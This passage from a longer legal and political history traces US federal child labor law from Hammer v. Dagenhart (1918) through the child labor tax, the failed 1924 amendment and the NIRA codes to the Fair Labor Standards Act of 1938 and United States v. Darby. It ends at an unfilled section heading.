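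The act set minimum federal standards, so it required little of employers in states that already had stricter laws, as several did. In North Carolina, it raised the minimum age from twelve to fourteen for any mill that sold its goods outside the state.

According to Schuman, the law covered about 150,000 working children and left out about 1,850,000, or more than nine in ten. Those left out worked in the fields, on the streets or in businesses run from home. Most of their work did not produce factory goods for sale in other states, so a law about interstate shipments could not easily reach them. Southern mills still had a good deal to lose, since they relied on children and sold much of their cloth out of state.

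### Clark's test case

Congress had delayed the start of the act for a year, and Clark's committee used the time to prepare a lawsuit. It raised money, hired lawyers and looked for a family willing to sue in the western district of North Carolina, where it expected the federal judge, James Boyd, to be sympathetic. It found Roland Dagenhart, who worked at a Charlotte cotton mill with his sons, Reuben and John. One boy was under fourteen and would lose his job under the act, while the other was under sixteen and would have to work shorter hours.

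The act penalized companies that shipped goods, not parents or children, so a mill owner would have been the more obvious person to challenge it. But a father who stood to lose his sons' wages was a more appealing plaintiff than a manufacturer who wanted to keep employing them. Five lawyers represented the family in the Supreme Court, far more than a mill worker could have afforded.

The suit asked Boyd to stop William Hammer, the US attorney for the district, from enforcing the act. On August 31, 1917, the day before the act took effect, Boyd declared it unconstitutional and ordered Hammer not to enforce it. The order applied only in Boyd's district, so the act was in force elsewhere for the next nine months while the government appealed.

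The Supreme Court heard the case in April 1918. The family's lawyers argued that Congress could ban only "outlaws of commerce", such as bad eggs and obscene books, which could do harm wherever they went. They said cloth from a mill with child workers was the same as any other cloth, and any harm from child labor happened at the mill, where the state was in charge. They concluded that Congress was using its power over trade as a pretext for controlling something outside its authority.

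The government replied that goods should count as harmful if shipping them had harmful effects. Each shipment from a lax state endangered children elsewhere, it argued, because competition made other legislatures reluctant to act. Congress had already accepted this logic in foreign trade when it banned imports made by convicts, since the ban was meant to protect standards at home rather than foreign prisoners. The family's lawyers answered that foreigners traded with the United States as a privilege, whereas Americans had a right to trade with each other.

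### The majority's reasoning

On June 3, 1918, the Supreme Court struck down the act by five votes to four. Justice William Day wrote for the majority that to "regulate" commerce was to control the means of carrying it on, which was the opposite of forbidding goods to move at all.

Day still had to distinguish the earlier cases in which the Court had let Congress do exactly that, which involved lottery tickets, impure food, the transport of women for prostitution, and liquor. In each of them, he wrote, interstate transportation was "necessary to the accomplishment of harmful results". A lottery ticket did harm when it reached a buyer in another state, and spoiled food did harm when someone ate it. But cotton goods were harmless in themselves, and the children had finished their work by the time a mill shipped them. The law let the goods travel freely after thirty days, which Day took as further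 evidence that Congress did not think them dangerous.

He then argued that manufacturing was not commerce, citing *Delaware, Lackawanna & Western Railroad v. Yurkonis* (1915), the coal case that Britt had raised in the House two years before. Commerce, Day said, began when the owner handed goods to a carrier or started them on their way to another state. Anything earlier was for the state to regulate, even if the owner had always meant to sell the goods elsewhere. Otherwise, he said, Congress would take control of almost all manufacturing from the states.

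Day also rejected the argument from competition, the reformers' main reason for wanting a national law. He accepted that a strict law might put a state's businesses at a disadvantage, but said Congress had no power to make other states use their police power "so as to prevent possible unfair competition". He pointed out that some states had set minimum wages for women or limited their hours, while others had not. He reasoned that if Congress could close interstate trade to states with weak child labor laws, it could do the same to states without a minimum wage.

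Day's last argument rested on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states and the people the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. In his view, factory work was a local matter and the act intruded on it. If Congress could control local matters by forbidding the shipment of ordinary goods, he concluded, "our system of government" would "be practically destroyed".

Day wrote that everyone would admit the need for limits on child labor, and the Court had upheld an Illinois child labor law only five years earlier. He thought uniform state laws might even be desirable. But on his reading of the Constitution, the states would have to make their laws uniform themselves, and by 1918 they had been failing to do so for decades.

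### Holmes's dissent

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, joined by Justices McKenna, Brandeis and Clarke. He agreed that Congress could not directly control how a state's factories operated, but argued that the act only barred certain goods from crossing state lines, which was squarely within Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. Holmes said that regulating something means prohibiting part of it, and that the Lottery Case had settled that Congress could prohibit the shipment of some goods altogether.

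Holmes thought the Court had held many times that a law within Congress's power was valid even if it also affected something outside that power. Congress had taxed margarine colored to look like butter so heavily that nobody could profitably make it, although making margarine was as much a local matter as weaving cotton. In the 1860s it had taxed the notes of state banks out of existence. The Court had upheld both taxes and refused to inquire into why Congress had passed them.

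He also noted that the Court had applied the federal food and drug law to harmless goods when a seller had used fraud to get the order. "It does not matter whether the supposed evil precedes or follows the transportation", he wrote, so long as Congress believed that the transportation encouraged it.

Holmes thought the majority had tacitly relied on its own moral judgment. If the justices were to decide which evils justified a ban, he could think of no better candidate than child labor, on which civilized countries agreed far more than they did on alcohol. But he thought that decision belonged to Congress, and that the Court had no business saying that prohibition was "permissible as against strong drink but not as against the product of ruined lives".

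On states' rights, Holmes argued that North Carolina remained free to run its factories and internal trade as it liked, but had no right to send the products into other states on its own terms. Without a Constitution, he observed, neighboring states could have kept the products out. The Constitution transferred that power to Congress.

### Which side had the better of the precedents

Holmes read the precedents more accurately than Day did. Day could truthfully say that most of the bans the Court had upheld dealt with things that did harm on arrival, but the Court had not based its decisions on that. *The Commerce Power and Hammer v. Dagenhart*, an article published in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review soon after the ruling, notes that the Lottery Case drew no such distinction. It says there was no known earlier case in which the Court had struck down a federal ban on shipping something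 simply because it was a ban. It also questions whether any legal principle could let Congress stop goods that cause harm where they arrive but not goods that cause harm where they are made.

The article also criticizes the decision for relying on Congress's motive. In the early nineteenth century the justices had sometimes decided whether a state law regulated commerce by asking what the legislature was trying to achieve. Chief Justice Roger Taney objected in 1847 that a state uses the same sovereign power in every law it passes, so its authority cannot depend on the legislature's motive. According to the article, his criticism is hard to answer, since every law presumably has some public purpose and nobody regulates trade for its own sake. The Court later came to ask what a law did instead. It held, for example, that state liquor laws regulated interstate commerce if they blocked imports,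 even though the states had passed them to protect health and morals. By that test the Keating-Owen Act regulated commerce, since all it did was stop shipments. Day said that the Court had no authority to question Congress's motives, but he relied on what the act "aims" to do and on the "thing intended to be accomplished".

Two smaller mistakes weakened the opinion. Day wrote that the act let goods travel freely thirty days after they left the factory, but the thirty-day period came before the goods left and applied to whom the factory had employed. He also described the Tenth Amendment as reserving powers "not expressly delegated" to the national government. The amendment does not contain the word "expressly", and Chief Justice John Marshall had emphasized its absence in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), which Day cited on the same page.

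The fraud case that Holmes cited is less decisive than he made it sound. The buyer in such a case is cheated when the goods arrive, so Day could have said that transportation completed the harm. Day also had a useful precedent from 1917, when the Court upheld a federal liquor law but said that its decision rested on the exceptional nature of liquor and gave no reason to fear that Congress could extend the power to other things. Holmes did not address that passage.

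Even so, the government had argued that interstate shipments did cause harm in the states that received them, by making legislatures there afraid to protect their own children. If that counted as a harmful result, the act met the test that Day had drawn from the earlier cases. His distinction between harmful and harmless goods therefore depended on his other claim, that competition between states was none of Congress's concern. He cited no case for that claim and defended it with the example of women's wages, which shows how far the opposite view might reach but not that it is wrong.

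Day's strongest point was that the government's theory set no clear limit on Congress's power. Wilson had made the same point in 1908, and Beveridge had conceded it with his redheaded girl example. Holmes offered no limit on what Congress could demand as a condition of shipping goods between states. The consequences of such a broad power were a serious reason to hesitate, but the Court had already accepted most of them when it upheld the bans on lottery tickets and the taxes on margarine.

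Later opinion was much harsher. A review on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss new scholarship, calls the decision "one of the most reviled judicial rulings in American history", and the Court itself overruled it in 1941. Critics have often said that the majority simply wanted to keep government out of business. *Creating Hammer v. Dagenhart* (2012), the article under review, by the legal historian Logan Sawyer, objects to a conclusion people have drawn from that criticism, that constitutional law merely expresses the justices' political preferences. The Court's willingness to uphold state child labor laws fits badly with the charge that it was hostile to all regulation. The majority objected to Congress, rather than the states, regulating child labor.

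After the decision, the Justice Department obtained a thirty-day delay while it considered asking the Court to rehear the case, but it decided against it before the time ran out. North Carolina's minimum age of twelve again applied to the state's mills that sold cloth to the rest of the country.

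## The tax, the amendment and the industry codes, 1919–1937

### A tax on employers of children

*Hammer v. Dagenhart* stopped Congress from using its power over interstate trade against child labor, but Congress still had the power to tax. The Supreme Court had long let Congress tax products it disliked, such as the yellow margarine Holmes mentioned in his dissent.

Reformers were in a hurry because the First World War was drawing children into factories. *The American Child Magazine*, Fullerton's 1976 thesis on the NCLC's journal, reports that many states suspended their child labor and school attendance laws. In November 1918 Senator Atlee Pomerene, an Ohio Democrat, proposed a child labor tax as an amendment to a revenue bill. The Senate adopted it by 50 to 12 and the House by 312 to 11, and Wilson signed it in February 1919.

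Pomerene kept the age and hour limits of the 1916 Keating-Owen Act. If a mine or factory broke them at any time during the year, its owner owed 10 percent of the whole year's net profits. Unlike the 1916 act, the tax also covered factories that sold all their goods within their own state. Owners owed nothing if they had relied on an official age certificate or made an honest mistake about a child's age.

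The tax raised almost no money. In 1920 the government spent $90,000 enforcing it and collected $2,380.20. The NCLC's journal called this a loss to the government but "an incalculable profit to the nation". Receipts would be low if the tax had frightened employers into dismissing children, but also if enforcement had been careless, and the figures can't show which happened.

Southern manufacturers again found a mill family to bring suit, and in May 1919 Judge Boyd again ruled for them in western North Carolina. The Supreme Court settled the question three years later in a different case from the same district.

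### *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture*

In September 1921 a federal tax collector, J. W. Bailey, sent the Drexel Furniture Company a demand for $6,312.79 because it had employed one boy under fourteen in 1919. That was more than two and a half times what the government had collected nationwide from the child labor tax in 1920. The company paid under protest, failed to get a refund, sued Bailey and won, and the Supreme Court upheld its victory in *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture Co.* (1922).

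Chief Justice William Howard Taft, who as president had opposed a federal child labor law as unconstitutional, wrote the opinion. He admitted that the difference between a tax and a penalty is sometimes hard to define. The distinction rarely matters when the same legislature may impose both, but after *Hammer*, Congress could tax a furniture factory without having the power to tell it whom to employ.

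Taft found several signs that Congress had imposed a penalty rather than a tax. A margarine maker paid tax by the pound, but Drexel would have owed the same $6,312.79 whether it employed one boy for a day or 500 children for a year. An employer who did not know that a child was underage owed nothing, and Taft observed that knowledge of wrongdoing is relevant to penalties, not taxes. The act also let Labor Department inspectors into factories, although collecting taxes was the Treasury's job. A court "must be blind", he wrote, not to see that Congress meant to stop the employment of children.

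The government pointed out that the Court had once upheld a tax that drove state bank notes out of circulation. Taft replied that Congress had power over the currency and could have pursued that aim directly. He warned that if the child labor tax stood, Congress could write a complete set of rules on any subject reserved to the states and tax anyone who broke them.

The exceptions that made the tax fairer to employers also made it look more like a punishment. A simple charge for each child employed, with no allowance for mistakes, would have looked more like a tax. Taft conceded that the Court might have had to accept a very heavy tax on a commodity. But he said the case could not be distinguished from *Hammer*, so a simpler tax might well have failed too.

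Only Justice John Clarke dissented, and he gave no reasons, according to the encyclopedia entry *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture Co*. Holmes, Brandeis and McKenna, who had sided with Congress in 1918, joined Taft. Many liberals outside the Court also agreed with the decision. Felix Frankfurter, a friend of the NCLC and later a justice, called the law "a dishonest use of the taxing power".

### The amendment of 1924

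In 1922 Samuel Gompers, the head of the American Federation of Labor, brought 25 national organizations together to draft a constitutional amendment. The version Congress approved in 1924 would have given Congress "power to limit, regulate, and prohibit the labor of persons under eighteen".

Under the amendment's second section, the states would keep their power over child labor, but a federal act would suspend their laws "to the extent necessary to give effect to legislation enacted by the Congress". If Congress set a minimum age of fourteen for factory work, a state limit of twelve would give way, but a state limit of sixteen would stand, because an employer who obeyed it would also be obeying the federal law. An ordinary federal age limit would therefore work as a floor.

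The wording did not guarantee that federal law would serve only as a floor, however. If Congress had instead made fourteen the uniform age nationwide, giving effect to that rule would have meant suspending the stricter state limit. Whether a power to "regulate" children's labor extended that far was debatable. The reformers were trying to raise weak state standards, and they left later Congresses to decide whether to impose a federal ceiling.

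Two other choices of wording caused more trouble. Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, wanted the power to cover only children under sixteen and later blamed a "lunatic fringe" for insisting on eighteen. Grace Abbott, who ran the federal Children's Bureau, had the drafters write "labor" rather than "employment" because many children worked beside their parents and were not on any payroll. Her reasoning was sound for families who did paid work at home, but the word also seemed to cover a girl washing dishes or a boy milking the family's cows.

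The House approved the amendment by 297 votes to 69 in April 1924, and the Senate by 61 to 23 in June, five votes more than the necessary two-thirds. Both major parties and President Calvin Coolidge supported it. Reformers expected the required 36 of the 48 states to ratify it quickly.

### The campaign against it

Clark of the *Southern Textile Bulletin* and the National Association of Manufacturers opposed the amendment on states' rights grounds, but members of Congress dismissed them as spokesmen for employers. Many other opponents were not factory owners. *The Child Labor Amendment Debate of the 1920's* (1992), an article in a libertarian journal that sides with the opponents, describes a coalition of farmers, Catholics, former opponents of women's suffrage, and conservatives from the northern elite.

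Farmers had the most obvious reason to worry. About 647,000 of the 1.06 million working children in the 1920 census were in agriculture, and nine in ten of those worked on their parents' land. Abbott said she had no plan to regulate farms but refused to exempt them, because nobody knew what farm work would be like in fifty years. The magazine *Power Farming* warned that Congress might forbid a boy to drive a cow in from the pasture until he was eighteen.

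Catholics feared the amendment would threaten their schools. Senator James Wadsworth of New York had predicted that Congress would one day let a seventeen-year-old work only if he had received a particular kind of schooling. This did not seem far-fetched at the time, because Oregon voters had passed a law in 1922 requiring children to attend public schools, and the Supreme Court did not strike it down until 1925. According to vLex's *Child Labor Amendment*, religious groups also expected the amendment to make educating children more expensive.

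Prohibition hurt the amendment further. A recent amendment had given Congress power over alcohol, and federal agents were now searching for it, so voters could easily imagine agents searching for working children. Some attacks were wilder. The *Woman Patriot*, a magazine founded to oppose votes for women, called the child labor amendment a socialist measure "promoted under direct orders from Moscow".

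Supporters answered that the amendment banned nothing, and that Congress had left farms alone in both of its earlier laws. Austen Fox, a New York lawyer, replied that granting a power "is not the best way to prevent its exercise". That was a fair reading of the text but a weak prediction of what Congress would do, because a Congress that regularly deferred to farmers was unlikely to stop their children from milking cows. Reformers could have removed the fear of such a ban by exempting family farms, but chose not to.

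Massachusetts held an advisory referendum on the amendment in November 1924, and reformers expected to win. The state already had strict child labor laws, its mills competed with southern ones, and both of its senators supported the amendment. But Harvard's president, A. Lawrence Lowell, led the opposing Citizens' Committee to Protect Our Homes and Children, Catholic priests preached against the amendment on three successive Sundays, and Boston's mayor, James Curley, switched to opposing it. Voters rejected the amendment by 697,563 to 241,461, almost three to one.

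The result is striking because Massachusetts had much to gain from a national rule. Southern politicians were sure that New England mill owners were behind the amendment, and Robert Taft, then a young Ohio legislator, supported it to help Cincinnati's industries compete with those in other states. But most voters did not own mills, and a referendum on the power to regulate the labor of everyone under eighteen raised concerns for them beyond competition from southern mills.

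By the end of 1925, sixteen state legislatures had rejected the amendment in both houses and only four had ratified it. By March 1927 there were 26 rejections and five ratifications. The rejecting states included Connecticut, Kansas, Vermont and South Dakota, so the opposition extended well beyond the South.

### State laws in the 1920s

While the federal campaign failed, many states tightened their own laws. Fullerton reports that 11 adopted an eight-hour day for children between 1917 and 1922, and that 23 had improved their school attendance laws by 1922. When Congress debated the amendment, all but two states barred children under 14 from factories, and 30 had an eight-hour day for children. But the NCLC counted 28 states whose laws fell below the federal standards of 1916 and 1919 in some way.

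Federal law deserves some of the credit for the early gains. It was in force for most of the time between September 1917 and May 1922, and an employer who already had to obey it had less reason to fight a matching state law. The NCLC used those years to press legislatures to raise their laws to the federal standard.

Child labor did not return to its old level after *Bailey*. The number of working children fell from 1.06 million in 1920 to about 700,000 in 1930, though the country had no federal child labor law from 1922 to 1930. The true fall was probably larger, because the 1920 census was taken in January, when farms had little work, and so probably undercounted working children. Whaples notes that most economic historians credit rising incomes, schooling and new machines more than legislation.

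By 1933 every state required children to attend school until age fourteen. The American Bar Association took this kind of progress as proof that a federal law was unnecessary. In hearings on the Economic Security Act, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Economic Security Act*, the association offered an alternative to the amendment, a model law that each state would pass and enforce itself. The plan resembled the NCLC's strategy of 1904 and had the same weakness, since a state that preferred a lax law could decline to adopt the model.

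### The industry codes of 1933

The Depression changed the politics of child labor. With about twelve million adults out of work, unions could argue that every child in a factory held a job that a parent needed. Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act in June 1933 to stop the collapse of wages and prices. Under the act, an industry's trade association drew up a "code of fair competition", and the president could make it binding on every firm in that industry. Firms that followed a code were safe from antitrust prosecution.

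The first industry code, for cotton textiles, took effect in July 1933 and set a minimum age of sixteen. That was two years higher than the Keating-Owen Act's limit for factories and four years higher than North Carolina's limit in 1918. The mill owners' trade association had drafted the code, after the industry had spent years fighting much milder rules.

The code solved the problem that legislators had complained of since Beveridge's day. It bound a mill in Georgia as tightly as one in Massachusetts, so no owner had to fear that a rival would go on hiring twelve-year-olds. The uniform rule was only one reason for the change. The bargain also gave owners a limit on how long mills could run their machines, which they wanted because they were producing more cloth than they could sell. Giving up child labor cost them little, because the code's minimum wage removed much of the saving from hiring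 a child and plenty of adults were looking for work.

Other industries adopted similar rules. The codes generally kept children under sixteen out of mining and manufacturing, and limited fourteen- and fifteen-year-olds to three hours a day in other work. Estimates of how many children lost their jobs range from 100,000 to more than 150,000. Courtenay Dinwiddie, who ran the NCLC, said the codes had achieved more in a few months than reformers had in the previous ten years. President Franklin Roosevelt announced in his 1934 State of the Union address that child labor "is abolished", but the codes did not cover farms.

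Newspapers disliked their own industry code, which from February 1934 required paperboys to be at least fourteen in cities of 50,000 or more and at least twelve in smaller towns. Sixty newspapers that had supported the child labor amendment as late as 1933 then opposed it.

The Supreme Court ended the codes in *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935). The government had prosecuted the Schechter brothers, who ran a poultry slaughterhouse in Brooklyn, for breaking the live poultry code, including its rules on wages and hours. The Court ruled unanimously for the brothers. It held that Congress had given the president the power to make law with almost no guidance on how to use it. It also held that the chickens' interstate journey had ended before the brothers slaughtered them, so wages and hours in the slaughterhouse affected interstate trade only indirectly.

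Child labor was not an issue in the case, but the cotton code depended on the same act and lost its force with the others. Congress could have fixed the first defect by writing the act more carefully. The second was more serious for child labor, because the Court still treated work inside a factory as a local matter, as it had in *Hammer*.

### The last ratifications and *Coleman v. Miller*

The Depression also revived the amendment. Fourteen states ratified it in 1933, four in 1935 and one in 1936. In January 1937 Roosevelt wrote to the governors of nineteen states that had not ratified, urging them to act. Three states ratified that year, which brought the total to 28, eight short of the number needed.

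Kansas, which had rejected the amendment in 1925, was one of the last states to ratify it. In 1937 its senate split twenty to twenty, and the lieutenant governor, who presided, broke the tie in favor. The senators who had voted no and several other legislators sued. They argued that the lieutenant governor was not part of the legislature, that Kansas could not reverse its earlier rejection, and that the amendment had expired after nearly thirteen years.

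The Supreme Court ruled against them in *Coleman v. Miller* (1939). The justices divided evenly on whether a court could consider the lieutenant governor's vote, so they gave no opinion on it. They followed the precedent of the Fourteenth Amendment on the earlier rejection. North Carolina and South Carolina had rejected that amendment in 1866 and ratified it in 1868, and Congress had counted their ratifications. The Court concluded that Congress, not judges, should decide whether such ratifications were valid.

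The Court treated the delay the same way. The senators' lawyers suggested several limits, from two years to seven, and pointed out that no successful amendment had taken more than about three and a half years to ratify. The Court found no basis in the Constitution for choosing among these limits. It said that whether a proposal was still timely depended on social and economic conditions, which Congress was better able to judge.

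The child labor law that Congress passed in 1938 made the amendment unnecessary. The amendment is still formally open to ratification because Congress set no deadline when it proposed it in 1924.

### Helping states keep goods out

The courts did uphold a different approach, in which Congress helped each state enforce its own standard against goods from elsewhere instead of setting a national standard.

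States needed federal help because of how the Court read the Commerce Clause. A state that banned liquor could close its own distilleries, but in 1890 the Court held that it could not stop an out-of-state seller from shipping in liquor and selling it in the original package. A state that tried to keep out child-made goods would likewise be interfering with interstate trade, and after *Hammer* Congress could not ban them either. In 1937 Robert Jackson, an assistant attorney general and later a Supreme Court justice, said that for the children the game was "heads they lost and tails they didn't win".

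Congress dealt with liquor in two steps. The Wilson Act of 1890 made liquor from other states subject to state law once it arrived. But the Court read "arrival" to mean delivery to the buyer, so people in dry states could still order liquor for their own use. The Webb-Kenyon Act of 1913 closed this gap by banning shipments of liquor into a state where someone intended to receive, possess, sell or use it in violation of that state's law. The Court upheld both acts.

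Congress then did the same for goods that prisoners had made, which manufacturers and unions regarded as unfair competition. The Hawes-Cooper Act of 1929 made them subject to state law on arrival. The Ashurst-Sumners Act of 1935 banned shipping them into a state in violation of its laws and required every package to carry a label naming the prison.

A Kentucky company that used convicts to make horse collars and harnesses tested the 1935 act. It gave a railroad 25 shipments without labels, and the railroad refused them all. Ten were for states that banned the sale of prison goods, five for states that required labels, and ten for states with no restrictions. Proper labels would have made the last fifteen shipments legal, but not the first ten.

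In *Kentucky Whip and Collar Co. v. Illinois Central Railroad* (1937) the Supreme Court upheld the act without dissent. The Court said it did not matter that horse collars were useful and harmless. If a state could lawfully ban a product from its internal trade because of the harm that trade did, Congress could stop shippers from undermining the ban.

The Court insisted that the ruling was consistent with *Hammer*, in which Congress had tried to control local production. The distinction was real in one respect, because the 1935 act left Kentucky free to run its prison workshops as it liked. But the states were trying to prevent competition from cheap labor, and the Court accepted that they could act against it. In 1918 Day had refused to let Congress act against the same kind of harm.

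The device could also be effective without covering every state. When the Senate considered the 1935 act, 21 states banned the open sale of prison goods, and they had more than 75 million people, well over half the country's population. If the same states had banned goods from factories that employed children under fourteen, a southern mill that kept its child workers would have lost most of its market.

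Members of Congress quickly looked for ways to apply federal power to goods made by children. The Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce's *To regulate the products of child labor* (1937) covers hearings held in May 1937 on five bills. Wheeler (1937) reported one of them to the Senate in June, in *Child labor. Regulating products of child labor*. The administration's broader bill on wages and hours contained the state-law device. Jackson (1937), in *Children of the Rich and Children of the Poor*, explained to a congressional committee that the bill prohibited sending goods into a state if the conditions in which workers had made them would have been unlawful there.

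Jackson thought this worth trying but did not like it much. He thought 48 standards would work like tariffs between states and be hard to administer. A prison label showed who had made a harness, but a shipper would have had to know the workers' ages and hours in every factory he bought from and compare them with the law at each destination. Jackson compared the method to "going round Robin Hood's barn". He argued that if the Court would let Congress enforce 48 state standards at state borders, it should also let Congress enforce one of its own. He wanted the Court to overrule *Hammer*, and kept the state-law provision in the bill in case it refused.

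## The national law of 1938 and what has happened to it since

The bill that Jackson defended in 1937 became the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938. Before passing it, Congress dropped the provision that would have used federal power to enforce each state's own standards, and set a single national standard for child labor instead.

### How the act passed

While the Supreme Court was striking down New Deal laws, Frances Perkins, Roosevelt's secretary of labor, had her department's lawyers draft two bills that the Court might uphold. She told the president she had locked them in the bottom drawer of her desk. According to Grossman's *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938*, an account by the Labor Department's historian, one bill set standards for companies that sold goods to the government, and Congress passed it in 1936. The other covered wages and hours across industry. Its drafters relied on several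 constitutional theories so that it might survive even if the Court rejected one or two.

Roosevelt added limits on child labor to the second bill because they were popular in Congress and he thought they would help a minimum wage pass. As one lawmaker put it, the president could now tell opponents of the bill that "you are voting against the prohibition of child labor".

Hugo Black of Alabama sponsored the bill in the Senate, which passed it 56 to 28 in July 1937. Republicans and southern Democrats, who together controlled the House Rules Committee, then kept it from reaching the House floor. By December supporters had the 218 signatures needed to force a vote, but the unions were fighting each other. The American Federation of Labor did not want a government board setting standards industry by industry, and pressed for a flat minimum wage instead. In the confusion the House sent the bill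 back to committee, 218 to 198. Samuel (2000), in *Troubled passage*, blames divisions within the labor movement for prolonging the fight over the bill.

Two Democratic Senate primaries in the South revived the bill. New Deal supporters won in Alabama in January 1938 and in Florida in May. Three days after the Florida result, a new petition to force a House vote gathered 218 signatures in two hours and twenty minutes. The House approved the final version 291 to 89, the Senate agreed without a recorded vote, and Roosevelt signed it on June 25. Members had proposed 72 amendments, almost all to weaken the bill. Southern employers said they could not afford the minimum wage, and their representatives got it cut from 40 cents an hour to 25 cents for the first year. The age limits were the same in every state.

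### What the act required

In the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, Congress set out to end "oppressive child labor". The act defined this as employing anyone under sixteen, or employing sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds in work that the chief of the federal Children's Bureau declared hazardous. The chief could let fourteen- and fifteen-year-olds work outside manufacturing and mining, as long as the work did not interfere with their schooling or harm their health. Parents could also employ their own children outside those two industries.

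The child labor ban closely followed the Keating-Owen Act of 1916. Nobody could ship goods to another state from a workplace that had used oppressive child labor in the previous thirty days. Employers who kept an official age certificate on file were protected from prosecution, and a conviction for one shipment again protected a company from prosecution for its earlier ones. Congress went further with the wage and hour rules, which applied to employment as well as to the shipment of goods.

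The act raised the legal standard in most of the country, since only eleven states had a minimum age of sixteen. But Schuman estimates that it covered only about 6 percent of the 850,000 children then working, or roughly 50,000. It did not cover messengers, delivery boys, children who worked in bowling alleys, or most farm children. Farm work was exempt whenever the law did not require the child to be in school, so a state with a short school year could leave its children free to pick cotton for the rest of the year.

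### Why the act is a floor

A savings clause in section 18 of the act provided that nothing in the federal rules on child labor would "justify noncompliance" with a state law or city ordinance "establishing a higher standard". The clause is still in force, in almost the same words, in section 218 of title 29 of the U.S. Code, *Relation to other laws*.

Where the federal act applies, a state can therefore keep a minimum age of eighteen for a factory job, but the federal minimum of sixteen overrides a state minimum of fourteen.

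The clause made the act a floor, so reformers could keep pressing for stricter laws state by state. It also rules out the argument that Congress meant the minimum age of sixteen as a compromise that states could not exceed.

The clause protects only state standards higher than the federal ones, but the act did not repeal lower state standards. A weak state law still governed every employer the federal act did not reach. In 1938 those employers employed some 800,000 children, so state law remained the only protection for most working children.

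### *United States v. Darby*

The Supreme Court ruled on the act in *United States v. Darby* (1941). The government had charged a Georgia lumber manufacturer with paying less than the minimum wage, denying workers overtime pay and failing to keep proper records. The case did not involve children, but the federal judge in Georgia dismissed the charges using the reasoning of *Hammer v. Dagenhart*, that manufacturing was not interstate commerce. Other lower courts had upheld the act, according to the encyclopedia entry *Darby Lumber Company, United States v.*, but this judge thought he had to follow *Hammer* until the Supreme Court overruled it.

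The government's lawyers returned to the argument from competition that Justice Day had rejected in 1918. No state acting alone, they said, could demand much higher labor standards than competing states. The Commerce Clause made this worse by stopping states from keeping out goods made under poor working conditions. Even a state that could protect its home market could not help its manufacturers compete in the other 47.

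Darby's lawyer answered that a problem common to all the states was not automatically a federal one. Every state had traffic jams, he said, but that did not entitle Congress to write a national traffic code. He also warned that if Congress could ban the shipment of any goods it chose, it could ban the shipment of goods made by workers of a particular creed or color.

Justice Harlan Stone wrote for a unanimous Court that the act was valid. He held that a ban on shipping goods between states was plainly a regulation of commerce, and that judges could not review Congress's motive. He wrote that Day's distinction between harmful and harmless goods was "novel when made and unsupported by any provision of the Constitution", and that *Hammer* "should be and now is overruled". The Court had upheld the prison-goods law of 1935 partly because it helped states enforce their own rules, but Stone did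 not require this of the 1938 act. Georgia had chosen not to regulate wages, and he held that Congress's power did not depend on what a state had or had not done.

Stone also upheld the rules that applied directly to work inside the factory. When a lumber mill saws a board, its owner does not know whether the buyer will be in Georgia or Ohio, so Congress could not keep goods made under substandard labor conditions out of interstate trade without regulating all of the mill's production.

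Stone took the opposite view of competition from Day. He held that Congress could decide that interstate trade should not become "the instrument of competition in the distribution of goods produced under substandard labor conditions". Such competition, he wrote, spread bad conditions from state to state and could destroy local businesses that treated their workers better. Congress could condemn it as unfair, as it had other business methods in the antitrust laws. But Stone relied on Congress's own findings in the act and did not examine whether competition had in fact lowered state standards. *Darby* established that Congress may act against a race to the bottom, but it is not evidence that one had happened.

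The decision was unanimous partly because James McReynolds, a consistent opponent of the New Deal, had retired a few days before. The justices who joined the opinion included Black, who had sponsored the bill in the Senate, and Felix Frankfurter, one of the lawyers with whom Perkins had discussed labor legislation.

### Why 1938 succeeded

The change in the Supreme Court is the best explanation of why a national child labor law lasted. Congress had been willing to pass one for two decades, and the Court had struck down two earlier laws that passed easily. The first, the Keating-Owen Act of 1916, won 88 percent of the votes cast in the House, a larger share than the 77 percent for the final version of the 1938 act.

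Reformers' chances at the Court had looked hopeless in the mid-1930s. In 1936 it struck down New York's minimum wage for women by five votes to four, a decision so unpopular that even Herbert Hoover criticized it. After winning reelection that year in a landslide, Roosevelt proposed adding up to six new justices. In March 1937, with that plan before Congress, Justice Owen Roberts voted with the Court's liberals to uphold a similar minimum wage law in Washington state. He later denied that the plan had influenced him. That case concerned state power, so it could not by itself have saved a federal child labor law. Two weeks later, the Court let Congress regulate labor relations in manufacturing because strikes could disrupt interstate trade. This decision helped reformers more, because it undercut Day's view that factory work was purely a local matter.

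High unemployment helped the law mainly by making it popular. In February 1938 a national poll found 67 percent of the public in favor of the wage and hour bill, and even in the South more people supported it than opposed it. But unemployment had been just as bad in 1933, and the Court still struck down the industry codes and too few states ratified the child labor amendment. Unemployment probably had its largest effect through the election that gave Roosevelt the confidence to challenge the Court.

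The earlier fall in child labor helps explain why the age limits caused so little trouble in the debates of 1937 and 1938, when most of the fighting was over wages. Cotton manufacturers had already agreed to a minimum age of sixteen in their 1933 code. The usual explanations for the fall are rising incomes, schooling and new machines, and Schuman adds competition from immigrant workers. The fall doesn't explain why the law passed when it did, because child labor had been falling for decades while federal laws kept failing.

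Employers in stricter states also had an interest in the law, which gave northern members of Congress a reason to vote yes. One Indiana congressman asked how canneries in his state could compete with Georgia canneries that paid women $4.50 for a week of ten-hour days. Isador Lubin, the commissioner of labor statistics, told Congress that cut-throat competition was forcing decent employers to exploit their workers to survive. But this interest cannot explain the change, because Rhode Island's manufacturers had already wanted equal terms in 1916, and New England's mills had wanted them in 1924, when Massachusetts voters rejected the amendment.

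The child labor provisions were the popular part of the bill and helped the minimum wage pass, so pairing the two probably benefited the wage more than the children at first. It also tied the age limits to a year of quarrels between unions over wage boards. Once the act passed, however, the minimum wage did much to reduce child labor. A Children's Bureau survey of 449 working children had found that half earned about $4 a week or less, and that nearly a quarter worked 60 hours or longer. At the minimum of 25 cents an hour, a 44-hour week cost an employer $11 whatever the worker's age, even if the employer had used a false certificate to get around the age limit. Whaples concludes that the national minimum wage made it uneconomical to employ most children.

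### The floor in wartime and after

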